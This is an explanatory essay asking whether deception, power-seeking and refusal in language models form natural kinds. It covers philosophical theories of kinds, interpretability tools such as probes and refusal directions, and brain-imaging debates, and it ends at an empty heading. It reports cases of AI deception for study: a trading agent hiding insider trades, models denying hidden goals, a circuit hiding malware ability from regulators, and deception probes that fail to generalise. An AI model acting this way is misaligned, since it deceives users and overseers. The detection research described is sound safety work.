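# Can deception, power-seeking and refusal be natural kinds? Folk-psychological and policy-defined categories in AI safety

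## What does it mean to ask whether deception, power-seeking or refusal is a natural kind?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong and how people might prevent it. Much of their work begins by sorting the behavior of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, into categories such as deception, power-seeking (getting money, computing resources or permissions beyond what a task needs) and refusal of harmful requests. They then measure how often each behavior occurs, look for its causes and build detectors for it. All of this assumes that the behaviors under one label have something in common besides the label. Philosophers call a category that meets this assumption a natural kind. It reflects structure in the world, so people can expect what they learn about some members to hold for others.

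Gold is the usual example of a natural kind. A chemist who finds that a few samples of gold dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids can expect the same of other gold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that all gold shares an atomic structure, which accounts for its other properties. The category "objects in this room" has a clear boundary but doesn't support this kind of inference. Finding that nine of the objects each weigh under two kilograms gives no reason to expect the same of the tenth, which may be a bookcase.

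The word "natural" describes the grouping, not where its members come from. Some elements are made only in laboratories, but they are still good candidates for natural kinds. So the fact that people build language models does not settle whether the models' behaviour falls into natural kinds.

A category or property is projectible if it supports reliable inference from observed to unobserved cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that evidence alone does not determine which terms are projectible. Every emerald examined so far is both green and "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if observed before some future date and blue if observed after it. The same emeralds therefore support both generalisations, which lead to different predictions about emeralds observed after that date. W. V. O. Quine replied that terms like "green" are projectible because they refer to kinds,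 but theories differ on what makes a grouping a kind. Ordinary terms can also fail to be projectible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes that "jade" refers to two distinct minerals, so a test on one piece of jade may be a poor guide to the next.

### Two sorts of safety category

Deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) are folk-psychological categories, meaning that they come from everyday talk about minds. People used these words, or similar ones, for one another long before anyone applied them to software, and the conditions for using them come from that earlier use. A typical case of deception in AI research is a simulated trading agent that acts on an insider tip and then hides this from its manager. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the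 standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Lying, on the usual view, is stating something false that the speaker does not believe, so a footballer's feint is deception but not a lie. Deception on this definition requires an intention and lying requires beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether language models have either. A researcher who wants to use the words must therefore weaken the definitions or find something inside the model that functions as a belief or an intention.

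An everyday word can refer to a natural kind without matching it exactly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, gives the example of kelp, which many people think is a plant but biologists do not. The green plants still fit what people meant by "plant" well, so the concept survives without kelp. A science of deception might likewise exclude some cases that people call deception and keep the category.

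Other safety categories are policy-defined, meaning that a document sets their boundaries. The main example is the category of requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. As OpenAI explained in March 2026, a fairly small set of rules cannot be overridden, while instructions can change a larger set of defaults. For example, a hard rule covers requests for help making a bomb, but users can generally set aside the default against abuse by asking the model to roast them. OpenAI intended the 2025 version to cover every reason for which its models should refuse.

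The dependence on a text is clearest in gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content-classification models that OpenAI released in October 2025. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025), a developer supplies a written policy at the time of use, and the model classifies messages by that policy. If the developer rewrites the policy, an acceptable message can become a violation even though its wording is the same, whereas rewriting a definition cannot turn lead into gold.

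"Refusal" can name either a folk-psychological category or a policy-defined one. It can mean the act of declining, which anyone can recognise in a person or a chatbot, or the set of requests that a developer wants the model to decline. Evidence that the act of declining has a single cause inside a model would not show that those requests have anything in common beyond the developer wanting the model to decline them.

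### Three questions that often run together

Someone who asks whether deception is "real" in language models may be asking whether the behaviour people call deceptive is similar enough across cases that findings about some cases hold for the rest. They may be asking whether the model's computation contains a state that is present when the model deceives, is absent when it does not, and helps produce the output. Or they may be asking a practical question about whether the category helps people write rules, assign blame or decide what to fix.

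The answers can diverge even for a single case. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, on average, it trades and does not admit it. For practical purposes, that output belongs with other deceptive reports, since it misinforms the user and a compliance officer would want to know about it. But no mechanism inside the system corresponds to the word "deceptive", because the coins are independent of each other and of what the user will believe. Findings about the behaviour of other deceptive systems may not hold for this one either. If the reward for concealment rises, a trader who lies to keep the profits will presumably lie more often, while the coin system will still produce the false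 report in a quarter of runs.

Shkolnikov criticises research that infers a deceptive mechanism from a deceptive-looking transcript, but grants that a broad behavioural definition can suit risk classification even when it is too coarse to explain why a model produced an output. That seems right, and it means two researchers can disagree about whether an output "is deception" without disagreeing about any fact.

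Real models can also behave the same way while differing internally. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) worked with two models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so the same denial is a lie from one model and an honest answer from the other, and nobody could tell which from the reply alone. They avoid the dispute over intention by studying "knowing falsehoods", a narrower category than deception that covers statements the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something when, for example, the conversation contains clear evidence for it or the model's training instilled it.

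A shared internal state would not settle the practical question either. Williams and colleagues describe three hypothetical circuits that withhold information the model has. The first hides the model's ability to write malware from regulators testing it, the second suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Interpretability tools might flag all three as a single deceptive mechanism, but a developer would want to remove the first and keep the other two.

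Policy-defined categories are easier to accept as useful, because someone wrote them for a purpose. It is unclear whether the requests they list have anything else in common, and whether training a model to follow the list creates an internal state that matches it.

### How researchers study the inside of a model

Researchers can look for an internal state in a language model by examining its activations. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Researchers can record all of these numbers exactly and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the field is odd because all the low-level facts are available,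 yet researchers still have to discover the variables that matter to the computation, as physicists had to discover subatomic particles.

A simple way to look for such a variable is to compare averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran models on true and false statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and took the difference between the mean activations:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

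Here $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation for the true statements and $\mu^{-}$ the mean for the false ones. The result, $\theta$, is a direction: a line in the space of activations along which the two groups differ. The same recipe works for any contrast that a researcher can put into two sets of prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts and then divides by the length of the difference, so that the direction has length one:

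$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

In a made-up example with two-dimensional activations, harmless prompts have the mean (1, 1) and requests for weapons instructions have the mean (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). Requests that the model declines because it lacks the ability have the mean (6, 1), which differs from the mean for harmless prompts by (5, 0).

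Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. To get it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the two lengths:

$$\cos = \frac{3 \times 5 + 4 \times 0}{5 \times 5} = 0.6$$

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven categories of refusal and related non-compliance in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were close to 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random would have a similarity very near 0, so 0.5 indicates substantial overlap between directions that are still far from identical.

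Steering tests whether a direction has any effect on what the model does. The researcher adds some multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running:

$$x' = x + \alpha \hat{r}$$

In the toy example, a harmless prompt at (1, 1) with $\alpha = 5$ moves to (4, 5), the average position of the weapons requests. If the model then declines the harmless prompt, the direction influences refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Joad and colleagues also ran the reverse operation, ablation, which removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction.

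A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies each component of the activation by the matching component of the direction, adds the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Many researchers instead fit the probe's weights to labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B pairs of prompts with the same factual statement as the reply, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. They averaged the activations over the reply, leaving out its last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the sentence was true, and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had received.

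The usual score for a probe is AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two lies the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a probe that reached 0.995 on the two models with the identical denial, so the activations contained a difference that the text did not show.

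A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the nonzero entries. Each entry is an SAE feature with its own direction, and researchers try to interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it. Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.8. They kept the top ten features for each category, which let them check whether two kinds of refusal involve the same features as well as whether their directions are similar.

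### Why projectibility matters for safety

Suppose a developer tests a lie detector on a model that has been told to lie in a game, but is worried about a model that, without being told to lie, hides sabotage in the code it writes. Examples of such sabotage are hard to collect in advance, so the developer has to infer from the game how the detector would perform on it. That inference depends on what the two cases have in common. If deception is projectible, the game result is evidence about the sabotage. But if "deception" covers different things under one name, as "jade" covers two minerals, the detector could pass every available test and still miss the sabotage.

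The results so far give some reason to worry. The standard version of the probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly prompted to lie. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The lies may still have had something in common. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations nearly always held something that separated lies from honest answers, although a probe can also get such a score from a quirk of one dataset. The problem may be with the category, or only with the direction that the researchers found using sentences about whales.

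More tests of this kind are hard to run, because researchers must decide whether a new case is deception before they can check whether a detector works on it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue from their work at Google DeepMind that researchers currently lack the necessary examples that they could confidently label as deceptive or honest.

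## What makes any category a natural kind?

Collecting labelled examples of deception requires some idea of what makes them belong together. Philosophers were debating this question about gold, tigers and diseases long before language models existed. Most agree that a natural kind should be projectible, meaning that what we learn from some members supports predictions about others, but they disagree about what, if anything, has to explain this.

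Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, defines projectibility for pairs of terms. "Emerald" is projectible relative to "green" but not relative to "oval". "Gold" is projectible relative to many properties, including a melting point of 1337 K and a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. "Dirt" is projectible relative to almost none, because sand, oil and soot can all be dirt and share little except being unwanted where they are, which is close to what the word means.

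Projectibility comes in degrees, because a generalisation can hold more or less widely and a term can support many generalisations or few. John Stuart Mill thought that members of a real kind must share an inexhaustible number of properties, whereas Charles Sanders Peirce required only one beyond the defining property. Khalidi thinks Mill required too many, though members of most familiar kinds do share a good many. A person can successfully infer gold's density from its colour, shine and malleability, or infer those properties from its density, without knowing why these properties go together.

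### Essences

Essentialists say that what makes a category a natural kind is an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a property, or set of properties, that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to the kind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived this idea in the 1970s with an argument that began with names, which Slater (2014) recounts in *Natural Kindness*. Someone who is badly misinformed about Aristotle's accomplishments can still refer to Aristotle, so the name can't simply be shorthand for a description. "Gold" seems to work the same way. People could be wrong about most of gold's visible properties and still be talking about whatever has the same underlying structure as their samples. That structure also causes the visible properties, which is why they occur together.

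Brian Ellis, a later essentialist, adds stricter conditions. If two kinds overlap, one must contain the other. And no kind can shade gradually into another, because people would then have to choose where to draw the line. The chemical elements meet this standard: chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no atom has a number in between.

Few other categories meet Ellis's standard. Slater notes that biological species seem to have no intrinsic property that could serve as an essence. Khalidi finds that even gold is untidy, since only a few of its isotopes last long enough to take part in chemical reactions, and a single atom has no melting point. Deception would fail the standard because it shades into tact and omission. Any species that evolved gradually from another would also fail, so failing is weak evidence that a category isn't a natural kind.

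### Boyd's property clusters

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, keeps the idea that something causal holds a kind's properties together but doesn't require every member to have all of them. Boyd's term for such a kind is a homeostatic property cluster (HPC), after the processes that keep a body's temperature and chemistry steady. The main conditions are:

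- A family of properties occurs together in an important number of cases, as a fact about nature and not about the meaning of a word.
- One or more "homeostatic" mechanisms bring this about.
- The properties and the mechanisms together define the kind, and researchers have to discover which of them count and how much.
- Some things have only part of the cluster, or only some of the mechanisms operate in them, and there may be no fact about whether they belong.

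*Informationally-Connected Property Clusters* mentions nine further clauses in Boyd's original presentation, some of which he probably intended as necessary conditions. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon 2014) explains that Boyd also let the cluster and its mechanisms change over time, and used "mechanism" loosely enough to cover almost anything that makes properties cluster repeatedly.

Type 1 diabetes fits these conditions well. Untreated patients tend to be thirsty, urinate often, lose weight and have high blood sugar. The mechanism is an immune attack on the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up and store sugar. Without insulin, sugar builds up in the blood and spills into the urine. The sugar draws water with it, which causes the thirst. The body also burns fat and muscle for fuel, which causes the weight loss.

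A doctor who knows this can predict more than the symptoms that led to the diagnosis. Insulin injections should help, but drugs that make the pancreas release more insulin should do little, because few of the cells that make it are left. Without treatment, acids from burning fat may build up to a dangerous level. The doctor can expect all of this in a new patient because the same process is at work. A patient with that process has the disease even without having lost weight.

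The category also has borderline cases. Some people have antibodies that reveal an immune attack while their blood sugar is still normal, and in some adults the attack is so slow that they manage without insulin for years. Doctors need cut-offs to decide whom to treat, but the underlying process has no sharp starting point. Boyd would not count this against the category. New species arise through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, so a definition that sorted every organism neatly would hide how evolution works.

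### Craver's objection

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, doubts that discovering mechanisms can settle disputes about classification, even if mechanisms hold kinds together. His argument concerns a rule that follows naturally from the HPC account: split a cluster if several mechanisms explain it, and lump two clusters together if they share one. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, illustrate the rule with psychiatry. If researchers found two mechanisms behind schizophrenia, they should recognise two disorders, and if they found one behind major and minor depression, they should recognise one. Neuroscientists have already split memory in a similar way. According to *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, their argument typically opens with H. M., who lost some forms of memory but kept others after surgeons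 removed his hippocampus to relieve severe epilepsy.

Diabetes looks like another success for the rule. Type 2 diabetes shares much of type 1's cluster, including high blood sugar, thirst and eventual damage to the eyes and kidneys. But it usually begins when the body responds poorly to insulin, and doctors treat it differently.

Applying the rule, however, requires deciding where a mechanism begins and ends. A person whose pancreas has been removed also makes no insulin, and without treatment would have much the same symptoms as a person with type 1 diabetes. The two have the same disease if the mechanism starts with the missing insulin, but not if it starts with the immune attack. Craver's own examples are infections. People catch HIV in different ways and then develop the same cluster of symptoms, whereas late syphilis can lead to different illnesses from a single original cause. Classifying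 diseases by origin will therefore give a different list from classifying them by what is now happening in the body.

Someone must also decide when two mechanisms are of the same type. The immune attack in type 1 diabetes differs in its details from one patient to the next, so if it is described finely enough, every patient has a separate disease. If the mechanism is described only as "too little insulin for the body's needs", types 1 and 2 become a single disease again. Craver argues that researchers can't solve this by ignoring differences that have no effect, because any difference they can detect has some effect, and calling an effect too small to matter is a judgement about what matters to someone.

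Slater quotes Craver's argument that the theory of kinds can't itself say which mechanisms are of one type without going in a circle. If mechanisms belong to one kind because a single kind of mechanism explains them, the same question arises about that further mechanism. If they belong together because they have the same kinds of parts, we still have to say what makes those parts the same kind.

Human interests affect which causes people use to classify a disease. A researcher who wants to prevent type 1 diabetes has good reason to start with the immune attack, because a preventive drug would have to stop it. A doctor treating an emergency has good reason to start with the missing insulin. They can agree on every biological fact and still group patients differently. Craver concludes that the HPC account may depend too much on convention to provide an objective way to choose between rival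 classifications. The causal facts don't determine a single classification, but that doesn't mean people invent diseases.

### Replies that keep the causes

Boyd allowed a kind to have more than one mechanism. Slater quotes Boyd's list for biological species, which includes interbreeding, reproductive isolation from other populations, common selection pressures and constraints on development. These act together on the same organisms, so there are no sub-clusters to split off. In diabetes, different patients have different mechanisms, and a prediction about treatment that holds for one group can fail for another. Failed predictions seem a better reason to split a kind than the number of mechanisms. Even when predictions fail, some philosophers would keep a kind together if its members share a function, as predators do. These points still don't settle where one mechanism ends and another begins.

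Onishi and Serpico accept that interests play a part and deny that this makes kinds arbitrary. People choose their purposes, but the world determines whether a classification serves them. A doctor can choose to sort patients by treatment, but that choice doesn't affect which patients will respond to insulin. Several classifications can therefore be good at once, while many others are still bad. I broadly agree, though on this view nobody can say whether a category is well drawn until someone has said what it is for.

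Khalidi keeps causes but drops the requirement that a mechanism maintain the cluster. He holds that a natural kind has core properties that cause many derivative ones. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a natural kind is a node with many arrows leading out of it. Gold's core properties are its atomic number and one of the few mass numbers that make the atom stable, and under suitable conditions these cause its colour, density and melting point. Purely conventional categories are not natural kinds on this view because no causal links connect their properties. The view has won some support because it is undemanding. *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis* adopts it on the ground that it still allows predictions and interventions without the problems of essentialism or HPC.

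Onishi and Serpico argue that Craver's problem returns when researchers draw the diagram. Suppose that a property A produces an effect if either B or C is also present. One researcher draws a single node for "A with B or C", while a second draws two nodes, one for "A with B" and one for "A with C". Both diagrams describe the same facts, but they contain different numbers of nodes and so perhaps different numbers of kinds. Researchers must also choose whether to put temperature inside the node for gold or among the background conditions. If temperature goes inside the node, gold at two temperatures could count as two kinds.

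### Stability without a mechanism

Slater drops the causal requirement and holds that stability is what matters for inference, whatever makes the cluster of properties stable. A mechanism isn't enough to keep properties together, since it may be unreliable. The thermostat in a guest room is a homeostatic mechanism, but guests will still be cold if the wiring keeps failing. A mechanism isn't always necessary either. An up quark has a particular charge, spin and mass, and it may simply be a basic law that these go together.

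The stability in question is like that of a clique of friends. If three of them are at the mall, the other two are probably there as well, however long they stay. Slater calls this "cliquish" stability and gives it a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\blacksquare\,\big[(K_1x \Rightarrow Kx)\wedge(K_2x \Rightarrow Kx)\wedge\dots\big]$$

Here $Kx$ means that $x$ has many of the properties in the cluster, and $K_1x$, $K_2x$ and so on mean that it has a particular few of them. The arrow means "makes it probable that". The black square means that all this would still hold if circumstances were different in relevant ways. With diabetes, for example, thirst and weight loss should make high blood sugar probable, and would still do so if the patient had come to the clinic a week later.

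Which changes are relevant depends on the field. In an example Slater borrows from the philosopher Marc Lange, doctors care whether a heart attack would have been milder if the patient had received epinephrine sooner, but not whether it would have been milder if humans had evolved differently. A cluster can therefore be stable enough for medicine but not for evolutionary biology. Slater accepts that a category may be a natural kind for one field and not for another.

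Onishi and Serpico object that Slater's account gives up inferences that scientists actually make. In 2013 Burrows and Sutton reported that a young planthopper, a kind of insect, has tiny gears on its hind legs that synchronise them when it jumps. Anyone who saw the gears in one specimen would expect them in others, because a structure that complex must have a genetic, developmental or evolutionary cause. But the stability of the properties already in a cluster is no reason to expect its members to share a new one. A defender of Slater might appeal to the stability of properties across a wider group of insects, but Onishi and Serpico reply that this still gives no principled reason to think the new property belongs to the cluster.

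They raise a similar problem about changing conditions. Solid and molten gold have quite different visible properties. Someone who knows the underlying structure can treat them as two states of one substance and predict how one will turn into the other. If we have only a stable cluster of properties for each condition, it is unclear what connects the clusters.

This loss is serious for AI safety. Stability across past tests is some evidence that a lie detector will also work on hidden sabotage, but knowing of a common cause would give a stronger reason to expect this.

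### Categories with other aims

Ereshefsky and Reydon think the accounts so far are too narrow because they all treat inference as the point of classification. They cite what scientists do. Microbiologists commonly define bacterial species by a family tree based on a genetic marker, a threshold of about 70% similarity in a DNA test, and as many observable traits as possible. Microbiologists chose the threshold because genetic and visible similarities tend to coincide there, not because a theory predicted it. They want a stable list that other laboratories can use, and their definition includes no causal mechanism. HPC also fits poorly with lasting differences within a kind, such as between males and females or between a caterpillar and a butterfly.

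Ereshefsky and Reydon assess the whole "classificatory programme", meaning the rules for sorting things, the aims that justify those rules and the resulting classifications. The rules must promote the aims, and either the rules or the aims must be empirically testable. The programme must also keep up with its rivals in producing successful classifications. The phlogiston theory of burning was testable but failed. Quinarianism, a nineteenth-century scheme that arranged animals in nested circles of five, also failed because naturalists didn't find the pattern it predicted.

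The requirement that sorting rules promote aims is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the account. Suppose researchers want to find models with hidden goals, but they label any output that misleads a user as deceptive. They would then apply the label to Shkolnikov's imaginary coin-tossing system, which has no hidden goal, so their rule would work against their aim.

John Dupré is more permissive. Under his "promiscuous realism", there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world, and everyday ones can be as good as scientific ones. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", though neither belongs to the botanical genus *Lilium*, and Dupré sees no need to choose between the two groupings. He also accepts a folk category of fish that includes whales. Ereshefsky and Reydon disagree, because "fish" no longer belongs to any progressive programme in biology. Dupré seems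 right that a cook and a biologist can both classify well. But the cook's categories may not suit the biologist's work, and a word that a safety researcher borrows from ordinary speech may likewise not suit safety research.

### Three tests

These disputes yield three tests for a category such as deception or refusal. The first is projectibility, which can hold for some properties and not others. High blood sugar predicts eye damage in both types of diabetes, but it isn't enough to tell which treatment will work. So a researcher should ask what the category is supposed to predict.

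The second test is whether a shared cause explains why the properties cluster. Correlation isn't enough, because the way someone collected the examples may have produced the cluster. Essentialists require the same cause in every member, Boyd allows several mechanisms to work together, and Khalidi requires only causal links of the right sort.

The third test is whether a kind is stable under a change of label or purpose. Changing a label should not by itself change what the members have in common. Boyd remarks that the definition of "gene" has to fit the facts of biology in a way that the definition of "fish fork" does not. But Ian Hacking has stressed that people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. Boyd replies that a classification can alter its objects only through ordinary causes, which researchers can study like any others. A change of purpose is a harder test,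 and few of these philosophers, apart from essentialists, expect a kind to pass it in every case.

| Account | Projectibility | Shared cause | Same boundaries for every purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | Required | Required, the same in every member | Required |
| Homeostatic property clusters | Required | Required, though several mechanisms may contribute | Not required |
| Kinds as causal nodes | Required | Required, with or without a homeostatic mechanism | Not required |
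| Stable property clusters | Required | Not required | Not required, since stability is relative to a field |
| Classificatory programmes | Required only if inference is an aim | Not required | Not required, but the sorting rules must serve the stated aim |
| Promiscuous realism | Some shared properties required | Not required | Not required |

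## Do everyday psychological categories match structures in the brain?

For most of psychology's history, researchers had to infer which mental functions exist from behaviour alone. Brain scanning gave them another source of evidence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, so researchers can compare a person's brain activity during different tasks. Many hoped to find that memory, attention and language each had its own region or network.

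Neuroscientists had long associated the hippocampus with navigation and with episodic memory, the memory for events in one's own life. *Cognitive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2023) explains that newer studies also link it to perception, attention, working memory, language and the processing of meaning. Many of these functions also involve numerous other brain regions. Neuroscientists call this a many-to-many mapping between structure and function. It gave rise to the debate over "cognitive ontology", the list of mental functions that a science of the mind should accept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the current use of the term largely to a 2005 paper on this mapping by the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston.

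A function that needs several regions is not much of a problem, because the matching structure could be the whole network. It is a bigger problem if one region serves different functions at different times, because researchers can't tell from activity there which function a person is using.

### Reverse inference

Researchers often infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. In one study, people playing an economic game punished players who had cheated them, and this activated the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain. Earlier studies had found activity there during rewarding experiences, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this "reverse inference". The inference would be logically valid only if nothing except reward activated the striatum.

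Poldrack estimated how strong such evidence is in the case of Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

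The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a task does or doesn't involve language. If $L$ stands for language and $A$ for activity in the region, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of language once the researcher has seen the activity:

$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(A \mid L)\,P(L) + P(A \mid \lnot L)\,P(\lnot L)} = \frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

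The activity raises the odds from even to about 2.3 to 1. The factor by which evidence multiplies the odds is called the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. The final odds also depend on the starting odds. Only 27% of all the comparisons in the database concerned language, rising to 45% among the 365 that activated Broca's area. Someone who guessed that a comparison concerned language, knowing only that it activated this region, would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

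Smaller regions gave stronger evidence: the Bayes factor rose to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The region researchers usually call Broca's area is about the size of a 28-millimetre cube, so the familiar named regions may be too large to support strong conclusions. All these figures depend on which experiments researchers had chosen to run and how they were labelled in the database.

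Deception has the same problem. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* pooled scanning studies and identified seven areas that were more active when people deceived than when they were honest. But in BrainMap, the left insula was most strongly associated with reward tasks, the right insula with pain tasks, and the left superior frontal gyrus with tapping a finger or pressing a button. Activity in any one of these areas is therefore poor evidence that someone is lying. The pattern across all seven might be more selective, as Poldrack thought networks could be.

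Some uses of brain scans avoid the difficulty. Henson (2006) describes "forward inference", in which researchers decide between theories by looking for qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain. If two tasks use the same process according to one theory but different processes according to another, a clear difference in the patterns favours the second theory, even if nobody knows what any single region does.

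### Changing the list of functions

Price and Friston proposed renaming functions to fit brain regions, so that researchers could predict the region from the function and vice versa. One of their examples was the left posterior lateral fusiform, an area towards the back of the brain. An earlier team had concluded that it identifies the visual form of words, because it responds more to written words than to checkerboards. Price and Friston instead suggested "sensorimotor integration", a label meant to also cover what the area does in other tasks.

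A label broad enough to cover everything a brain region does may be too general to help explain any one of its functions. A psychologist who wants to know why a child reads slowly, for example, will still need a category for reading.

Others would rather rebuild the list from data. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) describe how cognitive neuroscientists have begun to use "ontologies" from biomedical informatics. An ontology formally describes the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. In 2006, Poldrack took the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for genes, as his model. He thought strong reverse inference would require a similar vocabulary for the mind, because BrainMap's categories were as coarse as "attention" and "reasoning".

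The best-known attempt is a 2021 study by Elizabeth Beam and colleagues. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they used language processing and machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 papers that reported brain scans. They looked for circuits of brain structures that were associated with coherent sets of mental functions in the text, and arrived at six domains. They then compared these with two expert-written lists, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnoses and the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework for research on mental illness.

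The team checked the links between functions and brain structures on papers it had set aside, and they held up better for the new domains than for either expert list. It also tested whether each framework divided the literature into distinct subfields, and whether a domain's typical pattern resembled the results of individual papers. According to the science writer Grace Huckins, RDoC did fairly well on the last test, but only the data-driven framework did well on all of them. Beam still called the six domains a hypothesis and did not insist on dividing the brain that way.

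More recent work supports revising RDoC itself. Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, analysed 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They fitted models to 37 of the maps, then tested them on the rest and on 36 maps from another database. In their preferred model, each map reflects a general component that all tasks share, plus a component for its own domain. This model fitted better than the current framework, especially after they split RDoC's broad domain of "cognitive systems". Models with a general component are flexible and tend to fit well, so results on the held-back maps matter more than the fit to the original 37. If the general component is real, it would help explain why reverse inference is weak, because some of the activity in any scan would come from doing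 a task, whichever task it was.

Data-driven lists still depend partly on the old categories. Beam's team took its terms for mental functions from the text of the papers, and the maps that Quah and colleagues used came from tasks that psychologists had designed with existing categories in mind. These methods can show that researchers have grouped familiar functions badly, but they are less likely to find a function that nobody has thought to name or test.

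### Functions that depend on context

Another response is to accept that a brain region has no single function. According to Michael Anderson's theory of "neural reuse", the same neurons serve different purposes depending on what they are interacting with. Colin Klein has compared brain regions to the pistons in a diesel truck, which normally help drive it forward but help slow it when the driver uses the engine brake. A single description of both jobs, such as "moves up and down", would be true but wouldn't explain either of them.

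The scans may be too coarse to distinguish reuse from specialisation within a brain region. The hippocampus contains tens of millions of neurons, and different groups of them could specialise in memory, perception and language. Anderson argues that reuse continues at every finer scale, and cites single neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* that take part in both sensing and movement. Reuse can therefore occur even in single neurons, but the worm has only about 300 of them, so it may need to reuse them more than a human brain does.

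The philosopher Joseph McCaffrey thinks some of the apparent variability may come from the experiments. In *Concepts*, part of a symposium on Khalidi's book, he points out that researchers sometimes wrongly assume that two tasks measure the same function. Even when the tasks do measure the same function, different pieces of tissue may be doing the same type of thing, much as two copies of a book contain the same text on different paper. Khalidi replies that several tasks can plainly involve the concept of kicking although they produce different brain activity, so it is more reasonable to conclude that the concept doesn't correspond to a neural kind. McCaffrey's caution seems justified, since fMRI averages over very large numbers of neurons and could easily miss a common pattern. Until someone finds such a pattern, though, psychologists have no better way to pick out the concept than by what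 people can do with it.

### Must psychology answer to the brain?

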